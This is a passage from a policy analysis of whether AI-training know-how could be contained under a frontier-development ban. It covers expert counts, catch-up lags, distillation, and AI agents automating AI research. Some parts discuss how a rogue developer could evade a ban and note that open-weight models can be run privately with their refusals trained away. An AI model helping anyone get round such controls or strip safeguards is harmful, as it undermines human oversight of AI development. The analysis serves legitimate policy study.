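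A start-up's failure to produce a frontier model also does not show that its staff lack the skill. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) reported that training a frontier-sized model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars in late 2025, and might soon cost close to a billion. Many of the start-ups had chosen to work on something else. Periodic Labs, for example, led by the former OpenAI researcher William Fedus, applies AI to science. Anthropic's success is therefore the most informative case, since it had the money and tried to do the same thing as the company its founders had left. But it is one case, and its founders had billions of dollars and could work lawfully for years.

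### People who used to do the job

A count of current staff misses everyone who has moved on. Suppose the world has 300 key holders, and 15 per cent of them leave the work each year and are replaced by newcomers who become just as skilled. That makes 45 new key holders a year, or 225 after five years. The total number of people who have ever held the know-how is then

300 × (1 + 0.15 × 5) = 525.

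Only 300 of these 525 people are on a payroll where a government would look first. The other 225 might be retired, teaching, working in an unrelated field or employed by a company that uses AI without training it. The 300 and the 15 per cent are invented for illustration. At 5 per cent a year the total would be 375, and at 30 per cent it would be 750.

Real departures are hard to fit into this calculation. Blaze Media reports that 11 of LLaMA's 14 authors had left Meta by 2025, a much faster rate than 15 per cent a year, but many of them went on training models elsewhere. Someone who moves from Meta to Mistral is still in the pool, and if Meta then trains a replacement, the number of current key holders goes up by one.

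Know-how also goes out of date. The engineers who trained models on 1,000 chips in 2022 have never dealt with the failures that appear on 100,000. If a leaver's skill were useful for only two years, the relevant total after five years would be 390 rather than 525, because only the 90 most recent leavers would count. But if a ban held lawful developers at a fixed level, methods would presumably improve more slowly, and the leavers' knowledge would stay useful for longer.

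### Scarce or irreplaceable

A developer that can't hire one of the few hundred people with this know-how can try to train someone new. Whether they are irreplaceable or only scarce for now depends on how long that takes, which nobody appears to have measured.

Model training should be quicker to learn than weapons design, which takes a ten-year apprenticeship, mainly because feedback comes sooner. A weapons designer might wait years for a nuclear test, while an engineer with enough chips can try an idea on a small model and see the result within days. The field also keeps recruiting people from other disciplines. Anthropic has hired theoretical physicists, according to the recruitment analysts Zeki Data, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Reuters that his team included gifted mathematicians who would not otherwise have entered AI.

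DeepSeek gives a rough upper limit on how long a whole team needs to acquire the know-how. The company was founded in 2023 and released V3 in December 2024, less than two years later. Between V2 in May and V3 in December, the number of people credited with research and engineering rose from 105 to 148. Some of the 43 may have already worked there without credit, but if even half were new, newcomers were becoming useful within months. But DeepSeek had recruited people with solid research records. The median member of its Key Team had 501 citations, against 338 for the median o1 author.

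A student needs longer. Universities and companies have set up AI courses, but Sloan thought new students could take years to get up to speed. A fair guess is that a strong engineer in a working team with plenty of compute needs one to three years to become a key holder. This estimate is based on DeepSeek's timetable and the speed of feedback, and could easily be wrong. It also does not cover the rare researcher who comes up with the next big idea. Rao expected the supply of infrastructure engineers to grow but saw no way to produce more top researchers.

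For a rogue developer, the conditions attached to that guess may matter more than the number of years. The engineer at DeepSeek had experienced colleagues and large runs to learn from. A small group hiding a few hundred chips would have neither, so even talented recruits would learn more slowly. A defecting firm could probably train replacements while it kept working, because it would have both.

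## How quickly has the know-how spread so far?

A developer that can't hire the key experts may still pick up much of what they know. It can read papers, train on the answers of a rival's model, download open weights, steal files, or notice that another developer's approach worked. Outsiders can measure the combined effect through the catch-up lag, the time between a leader reaching a level of capability and a follower matching it. Most of the recent measurements put the lag at between three and eight months. By one count, it was nearly two years for GPT-3.

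### Copying GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier of the think tank Rethink Priorities, traces how other developers came to have similar models. It covers nine models, including GPT-3. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, within seven months, but held back the paper for about another nine. Meta was the first developer to set out to replicate GPT-3 and succeed, publishing OPT-175B in May 2022, after 23 months. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had tried and failed.

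Cottier estimated what the original and the copy had required:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

These are rough figures. His 90 per cent range for the cost of GPT-3's total compute is $15 million to $130 million. Newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient, explained part of the fall in cost, and he thinks published methods and free software had also made the work easier.

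He concluded that access to compute had held followers back most, and that the next obstacle was finding people who could handle training at that scale. Data was cheap by comparison, and most of the important ideas were public. He estimated that an average project of this kind spent 16 times as much on compute as on wages, though that comparison leaves out how hard it is to find people worth hiring.

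Cottier also tried to estimate how far money could substitute for skill. With about $2 million for compute, a developer replicating GPT-3 in 2022 would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about five times as much, $10 million, it could have managed with four people who had two years' combined experience training models with at least a billion weights, because the larger budget would cover failed runs and inefficient code. These estimates come from a simple model and a few cases, so the exact numbers don't deserve much trust, but they are one of the few attempts to put a price on expertise.

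The 23 months also include about 16 months before Meta started its project, which took 78 days, plus about four months to publish. Cottier thinks that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, and lacked only the insight that such models were useful and improved predictably with size. He ranks publicity about GPT-3 first among the things that sped followers up, ahead of donated compute and free training software. He guesses that if OpenAI had kept GPT-3 and the research behind it secret, someone else would have made the same discovery about six months later, with a range of one to 18 months.

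### Copying o1

Labs behind the frontier were already paying attention when OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to make the model reason at length before answering, and that results improved with more training and more time to think. It did not publish the training recipe, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a paper explaining the method.

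*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that several laboratories followed o1 within months, sometimes with several times less compute. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The essay also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement. The followers needed very little time once they knew that the method worked. The true lag was longer than these figures suggest, though, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

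DeepSeek already had part of the method, since its reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, predated o1. It may therefore have learnt from o1 mainly that a large investment in such training would pay off. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that others soon beat once one man had set it.

The essay also gives an example from outside language models. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a rival to DeepMind's protein-shape predictor AlphaFold 2, within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release. The team knew the general outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not its details or how DeepMind had trained it. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 per cent on a standard comparison, against 90.2 for AlphaFold 2, and may have used about half as much compute. So capable outsiders matched most of AlphaFold 2's performance from a rough description. Nobody knows whether more compute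 or inside knowledge would have closed the remaining gap.

### How far behind followers are now

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to measure because anyone can test them. Epoch AI scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many standard tests, or benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. The average rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with, not just come within the margin of error. An earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025 found a gap of three months.

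Other measures give different answers, sometimes for the same model:

| Follower | Tests | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models | ECI | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek reported | April 2026 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US government tests in five fields, some of them private | May 2026 | About 8 months |
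| GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks on networks | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber version of the ECI | Second half of 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Earlier frontier scores | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Earlier frontier scores | December 2026 | 177 days |

The DeepSeek rows come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, which were chosen in advance and include some that are not public, V4 performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek claimed a gap of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

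CAISI's method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It assumes that a model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. On the scale that CAISI reports, 200 points triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were about 12 times better. If V4 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. Eight months can therefore be a large difference in practice.

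A likely reason for the disagreement is that followers tune their models to public benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that leading companies don't always release their best models, so its four-month estimate may be too low.

The GLM-5.2 figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The Chinese model matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which is four months older, on short tasks of every difficulty. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI puts more weight on the short tasks because it had more of them. It had found a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models had gained ground. AISI warns against applying the result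 beyond cyber skills.

The gain may not have lasted. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found the newer GLM-5.3 further back. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, another Chinese model, well below the latest frontier models. The two most recent rows come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counted the days from a frontier score until a given open-weight model first matched it.

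### What a follower can skip

Training a model once costs much less than finding out how to train it. Denain and Wu (2026) compared spending at three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6 per cent went on the final runs that produced released models. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two Chinese firms that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data (training text that models generate) and models that were never released.

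These ratios put a rough upper limit on how much a follower could save by knowing other people's results. If it knew in advance every choice a leader had made, it would pay only for the final run, which would be about a tenth of the leader's spending at OpenAI's ratio and a little under a quarter at MiniMax's. Real savings must be smaller, because some of the leader's other spending was on data the follower would also need, or on research unrelated to the released models.

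Followers don't seem to come close to that ceiling. If they could skip most experiments, final runs should take up a much larger share of their compute budgets than of a leader's. Of MiniMax and Z.ai, only MiniMax fits this prediction. Even its higher share depends heavily on one video model whose compute Denain and Wu had to estimate, and without the company's video models the median falls to 12.2 per cent. Cottier's older estimates also suggest the gap is small, with the final run taking 24 per cent of GPT-3's compute budget and 28 per cent of OPT-175B's.

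There are at least two possible explanations for why followers repeat the experiments. Perhaps little of what leaders learn gets out. Or followers may learn which ideas work but still need the experiments to adapt those ideas to their own data and chips and to teach their staff to recognise trouble. Khariton's team repeated the calculations behind a stolen bomb design, and a laboratory that wants to understand a borrowed method may have to do much the same. Under a ban, a defector with a good memory would be very valuable if the first explanation is right, while compute for practice runs would matter more if the second is.

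### Three times a year or sixty?

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for training falls vary widely. Ho and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a little under threefold a year, and Epoch AI, where several of them worked, uses a figure of about three. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants a halt to frontier development, estimates a 16- to 60-fold yearly fall for a developer that is catching up.

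Taking a level that first required 10²⁶ operations, the estimates imply these costs for somebody reaching it later:

| | Threefold a year | 16-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year later | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Two years later | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² |

At the fastest rate, the job would within two years need less compute than Hugging Face's SmolLM3.

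The figures measure different things. Ho and colleagues compared how well models predict text, so their figure mostly reflects better model designs and training algorithms. A catch-up figure compares the first model to reach a capability with later ones that match it by any means, including cleaner data, more reinforcement learning and training on the answers of stronger models. It also includes any compute the first developer wasted by being first. If a follower trains on a larger model's outputs, the figure leaves out the compute that went into the larger model.

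Catch-up figures in Epoch's data can be very high. Google's Gemma 2 9B, from June 2024, scores 119.5 on the ECI, and the version of GPT-4 from a year earlier scores 121.8, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 49 times as much compute, which falls inside MIRI's range. But in July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.8 on an estimated hundredth of the compute. Because both models came out that month, the difference in compute can't be yearly progress. Epoch thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, and a catch-up rate measured from an inefficient leader will look very fast.

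The lower figure better shows how quickly researchers improve their methods, and the higher one shows what a follower can do while strong models are available to imitate. Even with such models, few people would expect a sixtyfold fall to continue for long across all skills. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model trained on another's outputs could match its broad abilities at a hundredth of the size.

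### Learning from a rival's model

Epoch thinks the channel that helps followers most is distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends a leading model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This takes little text compared with a full training run, which may use trillions of tokens. DeepSeek passed R1's skills to smaller models with about 4 billion tokens. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's model Claude, an estimate based on Anthropic's accusation and a guess at the length of each exchange.

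Distillation produced very large savings in a few tests, but mostly in the narrow skills that the examples covered. The student model's size also limits its performance. On a hard mathematics exam for school pupils, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a student model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. Epoch AI guesses that across a broad range of skills, distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold, but less than tenfold. Building a model that reasons well in many settings also takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so the follower still has to write tasks and run that training itself.

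A distiller can learn only from the outputs it can get from a rival's model. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did badly at developing software exploits. American officials had accused its maker, Moonshot, of distilling from Anthropic's models. Companies can also limit distillation by hiding a model's reasoning, blocking suspicious accounts or keeping their best models for selected customers. Distillation and these measures have little to do with experts, and restrictions on where people work would not affect them.

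### Weights, files and people

A developer who downloads open weights gets the finished model but none of the skill needed to train it. Before Meta released OPT-175B, other developers had built nine models like GPT-3, but none had made the weights widely available. Cottier estimated that after the release, hundreds to thousands of people had the means to run such a model. He thought a good computer science graduate with three months to work on it could get BLOOM, a similar open model, to generate 150 million English words in a day for $240 of compute.

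The explicit part of the know-how spreads through papers and free software. Several projects Cottier studied, including Meta's, relied on training code that the chip company Nvidia published.

Theft can spread the same kind of knowledge. Cottier left out leaks and espionage because they didn't seem to have mattered by 2022. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI data centres. Laboratories have asked Congress for an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Successful theft usually stays secret, and nobody has published an estimate of how much time it has saved.

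People who change companies can bring both secrets and skills, and those who stay often share news with people elsewhere through gossip. Epoch AI doubts that this helps lagging companies much more than leading ones. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but many more leave universities for the richest labs, which pay the most. Epoch AI reports that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for local prices.

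Epoch therefore concludes that copying and distillation narrow the gap but cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A follower that copies a method still has to do a new training run, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Even a follower that could hire any expert would face this delay.

### The share that people carry

No study has isolated how much of the spread depends on people. Such a study would need to compare two trailing companies with the same chips, published information and access to rivals' models, only one of which could hire from the leaders. Economists have estimated how much firms gain from each other's research in general. One estimate that Epoch cites is that a 10 per cent rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology raises a company's market value by 2 to 3 per cent. But that figure combines hiring with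 every other way research spreads, and it doesn't measure capability.

The remaining evidence is indirect. DeepSeek came within months of the frontier with few staff from the leading American companies, so hiring from those companies can't be essential. The RoseTTAFold team also worked without insiders, but its members were specialists in protein structure. Both cases suggest that a strong team can make up for a lack of contact with the leaders through its own work within months, but neither is evidence about weak teams.

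If the rumour about Anthropic is true, a first-rate laboratory that already has the staff, software and chips needs roughly two weeks to build a working prototype after learning only that something works. DeepSeek took four months to release a comparable model. Better staff may not explain the whole difference, because Anthropic also had more chips and DeepSeek's four months produced a finished product rather than a prototype.

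### Why today's lag says little about a ban

All these lags arose while researchers could change jobs, publish, and use each other's products, so they don't show how much a restriction would slow the spread. Suppose a follower matched a leader's method four months later by hiring people who knew it. A hiring ban would have delayed it by one more month if it could have worked the method out from public hints in five months, but by 32 more months if that would have taken three years.

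The published figures also describe the most successful followers. Epoch takes the best open model on each day, so a developer that fell short, as EleutherAI did in trying to match GPT-3, doesn't affect the average. A typical follower is further behind, and a small covert group would probably be further behind still.

Today's followers can also distil the leaders' new models and use them to see which approaches are worth copying. If a ban stopped the leaders, a rogue developer could still use everything published up to that point, and the most capable existing model would be a fixed target. To go beyond that model, though, the developer would have to make its own discoveries and go through the failures that leaders go through now, so its progress might look more like OpenAI's than DeepSeek's.

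Late in 2026 two of the channels, chips and access to models, started to narrow. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the American government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. The article estimates that the Chinese lag could grow from three to six months to as much as nine. This is a trade press forecast, and a widely used index had changed its tests at about the same time, so some of the apparent decline may be due to the new tests. Researchers could still move as before, so even a confirmed nine-month lag would not show how much restricting them would add.

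## Can AI systems supply the know-how that people would otherwise carry?

In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi could assume that only people had tacit skill. Even when weapons designers used computer codes, someone with judgement had to decide when to trust the results. Today a developer that can't hire experts can ask an AI system to write the training code, run the trials and investigate the crashes. If the system does this well enough, keeping experts away from a banned project achieves much less.

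Observers disagree about how far this has gone. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes some who thought the growing use of AI in laboratories meant that full automation of AI research was coming, and others who saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software. Most of the evidence since then comes from developers, who have the best access but also a commercial interest in impressive figures.

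### Work with a fixed goal

*When AI builds itself* describes a test that Anthropic runs on every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model, and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

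Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs became 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative than the comparison with the human, because someone with several weeks might achieve a speed-up well above 4 times. Anthropic gives no figure for a person given that long.

The goal and the score in this test are set in advance, which makes the work easy to hand over to an AI. The skills that looked most tacit in the training of SmolLM3 involved faults with no obvious cause. Anthropic describes a relevant case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash, then confirmed a fix.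 This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two to three days.

An experienced engineer might have guessed the cause from having seen a similar problem. Claude apparently found it by patiently ruling out other causes, which is also how Hugging Face's team found the error in its random seeds. So a developer may not need the engineer's experience if it can run enough tests. But Anthropic chose this example, and one success doesn't show how often the approach works. The company also reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude.

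### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic also tried to test judgement. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, then decided whether the model's suggestion or the human's was better. It chose the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51 per cent of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time.

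The human had done badly at all of these moments, so beating the human about half the time was not impressive. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. A model like this could help a weak team avoid some dead ends, but it would add less to a team that already chose well.

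In a longer experiment, Anthropic had a group of agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision) work on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. They devised every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

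The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. This is a serious weakness if agents are meant to replace experts, because one of an expert's main jobs is knowing which small-scale results will hold at larger scale.

### Who leads the work

In September 2026, two developers published estimates of how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of AI's share of the company's research and development. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, called "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

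According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. Anthropic built the index behind these figures from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that developers have no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

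*Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measurement, OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

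Large shares of AI-led work need not produce equally large gains in speed, because the slowest remaining part sets the pace. If work falls into parts with shares s₁, s₂ and so on, and AI makes each part k₁, k₂ and so on times faster, the whole becomes

1 / (s₁/k₁ + s₂/k₂ + …)

times faster. Suppose Anthropic's percentages reflect how long each kind of work used to take. If Claude did its 26 per cent in no time at all and nothing else changed, research would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. If the 64 per cent done jointly also became 1.5 times faster, the result would be 1/(0.10 + 0.64/1.5), or about 1.9. This fits Anthropic's finding that its research pace has not doubled in any sustained way. It fits less well with a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic itself thought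 the true figure was somewhat lower.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, reviewed an earlier set of Anthropic's staff surveys and recommended a bigger sample and more detailed answer options. It wrote that Anthropic's evidence alone would probably have led it to reject the claim that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the claim because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key areas.

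METR then got much closer access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders therefore can't check much of the assessment. If that is the real reason, how a laboratory organises its agents has become a trade secret that a rogue developer would have to steal or work out.

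*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports an independent test that did not rely on a company's records. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question differently. Still, the agents' sound engineering and unconvincing research match what the companies report about their own staff, who still choose the problems and judge the answers.

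A rogue developer would care more about engineering than about research judgement. It could take its research direction from published methods, and it would not need to persuade a reviewer, since the model's scores would show whether a training run had worked. Agents' lack of judgement would hurt it mainly when it tried to go beyond those methods.

### Can a model lend skill to a novice?

Those measurements all come from places full of experts. A better test of whether AI can replace missing expertise would give AI to people without that expertise and compare them with similar people who don't have AI. Hong and colleagues did this for biology in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work through a set of virology laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and language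 models.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent. None of these differences was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models may have helped somewhat, but they did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers over one summer.

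Because so few people in either group finished, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit for the whole sequence. The models it tested are also more than a year old. Even so, the trial is the best direct evidence on whether people can learn hands-on skills from a model, and it supports the old view that reading good instructions is not enough.

In the biology trial, a person had to carry out the model's advice by hand and notice what had gone wrong before asking about it. Training a model is software work, so an AI agent can run the code itself, read the error message and try again within minutes, and the user never has to acquire the skill. A comparable trial of novices training models would therefore probably show a larger benefit from AI help, although nobody seems to have run one with a large model and thousands of chips.

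Novices might still struggle at the points where OpenAI's researchers intervene. An experienced person sees that an agent has misread a result and redirects it, but a beginner may miss the mistake, which can then affect everything that follows. One Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks" and they realised they no longer knew what they had been doing. A beginner would have that problem more often and have fewer ways to fix it.

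### Drawing rules out of what experts do

AI could also weaken the argument by making tacit knowledge explicit. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics tutoring. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to pupils' mistakes and turned their answers into a three-step framework. Cho and colleagues instead took 320 short conversations in which a pupil made a mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's, and gave them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked the model to extract the experts' way of thinking as a list of steps.

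The researchers then recruited 500 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics and gave them different guidance, or none, before asking them to reply to pupils' mistakes. They dropped those who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check, which left 456. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring.

| Guidance the novices received | How far their replies fell short of the experts' |
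|---|---|
| None | 0.84 points |
| Steps that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| The framework from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Steps that GPT-4o drew from the conversations | −0.09 |

The model's steps beat the experts' own account by about half a point, a statistically significant difference, mainly by making the novices' replies sound more caring. The replies were not significantly more useful. In the model's steps, tutors begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and end with encouragement. The experts did this in practice, but their framework listed it as one option among many. This is a small example of people knowing more than they can tell, though the rule is fairly simple and a patient observer might have spotted it. The result might also have been different if a person had done all the scoring.

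A frontier laboratory has records that would suit the same method, such as code changes, logs of failed runs, and messages in which senior staff explain why they stopped one experiment and started another. A defecting firm would own such records and could use them to train replacements or give them to its agents. A small group starting from scratch would have none, so the second row of the table is more relevant to it. There GPT-4o, using only what it had learnt from its general training, did about as well as the experts' framework.

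Collins objects to treating all tacit knowledge this way. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he distinguished three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is unwritten only because of how people happen to deal with each other, as when an expert doesn't realise what a visitor needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, such as knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person gets it only by taking part. His example is cycling in traffic, which requires a sense of what other road users expect, and this varies by place and over time. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) he argued that computers would not master human language until they were embedded in human society.

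Language models have since become fluent without living in any society, which is a problem for that prediction. But they learnt from what communities wrote down, and a small group of specialists settles a good deal in conversation, such as which laboratory's results can be trusted and which popular idea everybody has quietly given up. Western physicists had this difficulty with the Russian sapphire measurements, since part of what they lacked was a reason to believe them.

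Model training seems to involve a lot of relational knowledge, little somatic knowledge and an uncertain amount of collective knowledge. Methods like Cho and colleagues' could make relational knowledge less of a barrier. Collective knowledge would protect a laboratory's lead in choosing new directions more than its lead in running known methods, because people can judge a known method better from its loss curve than from a community's opinion.

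### What juniors stop learning

Automation may also make human expertise scarcer. OpenAI reports that several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also fell, and as far as the company knows, the questions did not move to another channel where people answer them. The company presents this as the removal of a bottleneck. An Anthropic employee saw a drawback, writing that small favours between colleagues used to create "a little debt, a little mutual awareness", and that each question put to Claude is a missed chance to work with someone. That mutual awareness is close to what Sims calls transactional knowledge.

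Newcomers may lose the most. Noam Brown of OpenAI said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most research tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*, which warned young researchers that internships at OpenAI were likely to be scarce.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, built an economic model of this effect. In the model, novices do routine tasks for low pay and learn by watching the experts they work with. When they become experts themselves, their skill equals that of the best expert they met, or the quality of their own best idea if that is higher. If machines do the routine tasks, novices meet fewer experts, and the next generation is less skilled. Firms automate too much because they don't bear this cost. The yearly loss of economic growth, in percentage points, is

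Δg = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

where g is the existing growth rate, a is the share of entry-level tasks that machines take over, x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, θ measures how much experts differ in skill, and T is the number of years people spend as novices. Ide sets g at 2 per cent, x at 65 per cent, θ at 0.5 and T at 20. Automating 5 per cent of entry-level tasks then costs about 0.05 points of growth a year, and automating 30 per cent costs about 0.35.

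Ide calls these figures illustrations and leaves out any speedup in innovation from AI. The figures describe a whole economy. The mechanism should work faster in a field where people become experts in a few years, since a smaller T makes the yearly loss larger. The model also assumes that every entry-level task teaches something, which seems doubtful for some chores that agents have taken over. In Ide's model, AI assistants can partly make up for missing skills, but they also give novices less reason to learn.

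If the effect is real, fewer people would hold the know-how after a few years, and those people would depend on AI systems to use it. A government watching only the experts would find its task easier even as the know-how moved into model weights. A senior engineer can help one project at a time and takes years to replace, whereas anyone who copies a model's weights can run as many copies as they have chips for. Guarding the know-how in weights means protecting files from theft and deciding who may use the model.

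Developers have begun to limit what their models tell users about building AI. According to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, a newsletter issue from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic released two otherwise identical models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5, the widely available one, does not answer questions about distillation and gives deliberately worse answers about building cutting-edge AI. Rules like these resemble a ban on experts advising outsiders, but a company can enforce them more thoroughly because every question passes through its own computers.

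### What a rogue developer could run

Such rules don't bind someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, because they can run it privately and train away its refusals. The abilities of open-weight models therefore set a minimum for the help available outside any control on people or companies. On general benchmarks, these models score well below the best closed models. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra 53 points each on its index, and the third-strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.3 Flash, 42. The index covers many kinds of task, and there seems to be no public measurement of how well open-weight models do AI research.

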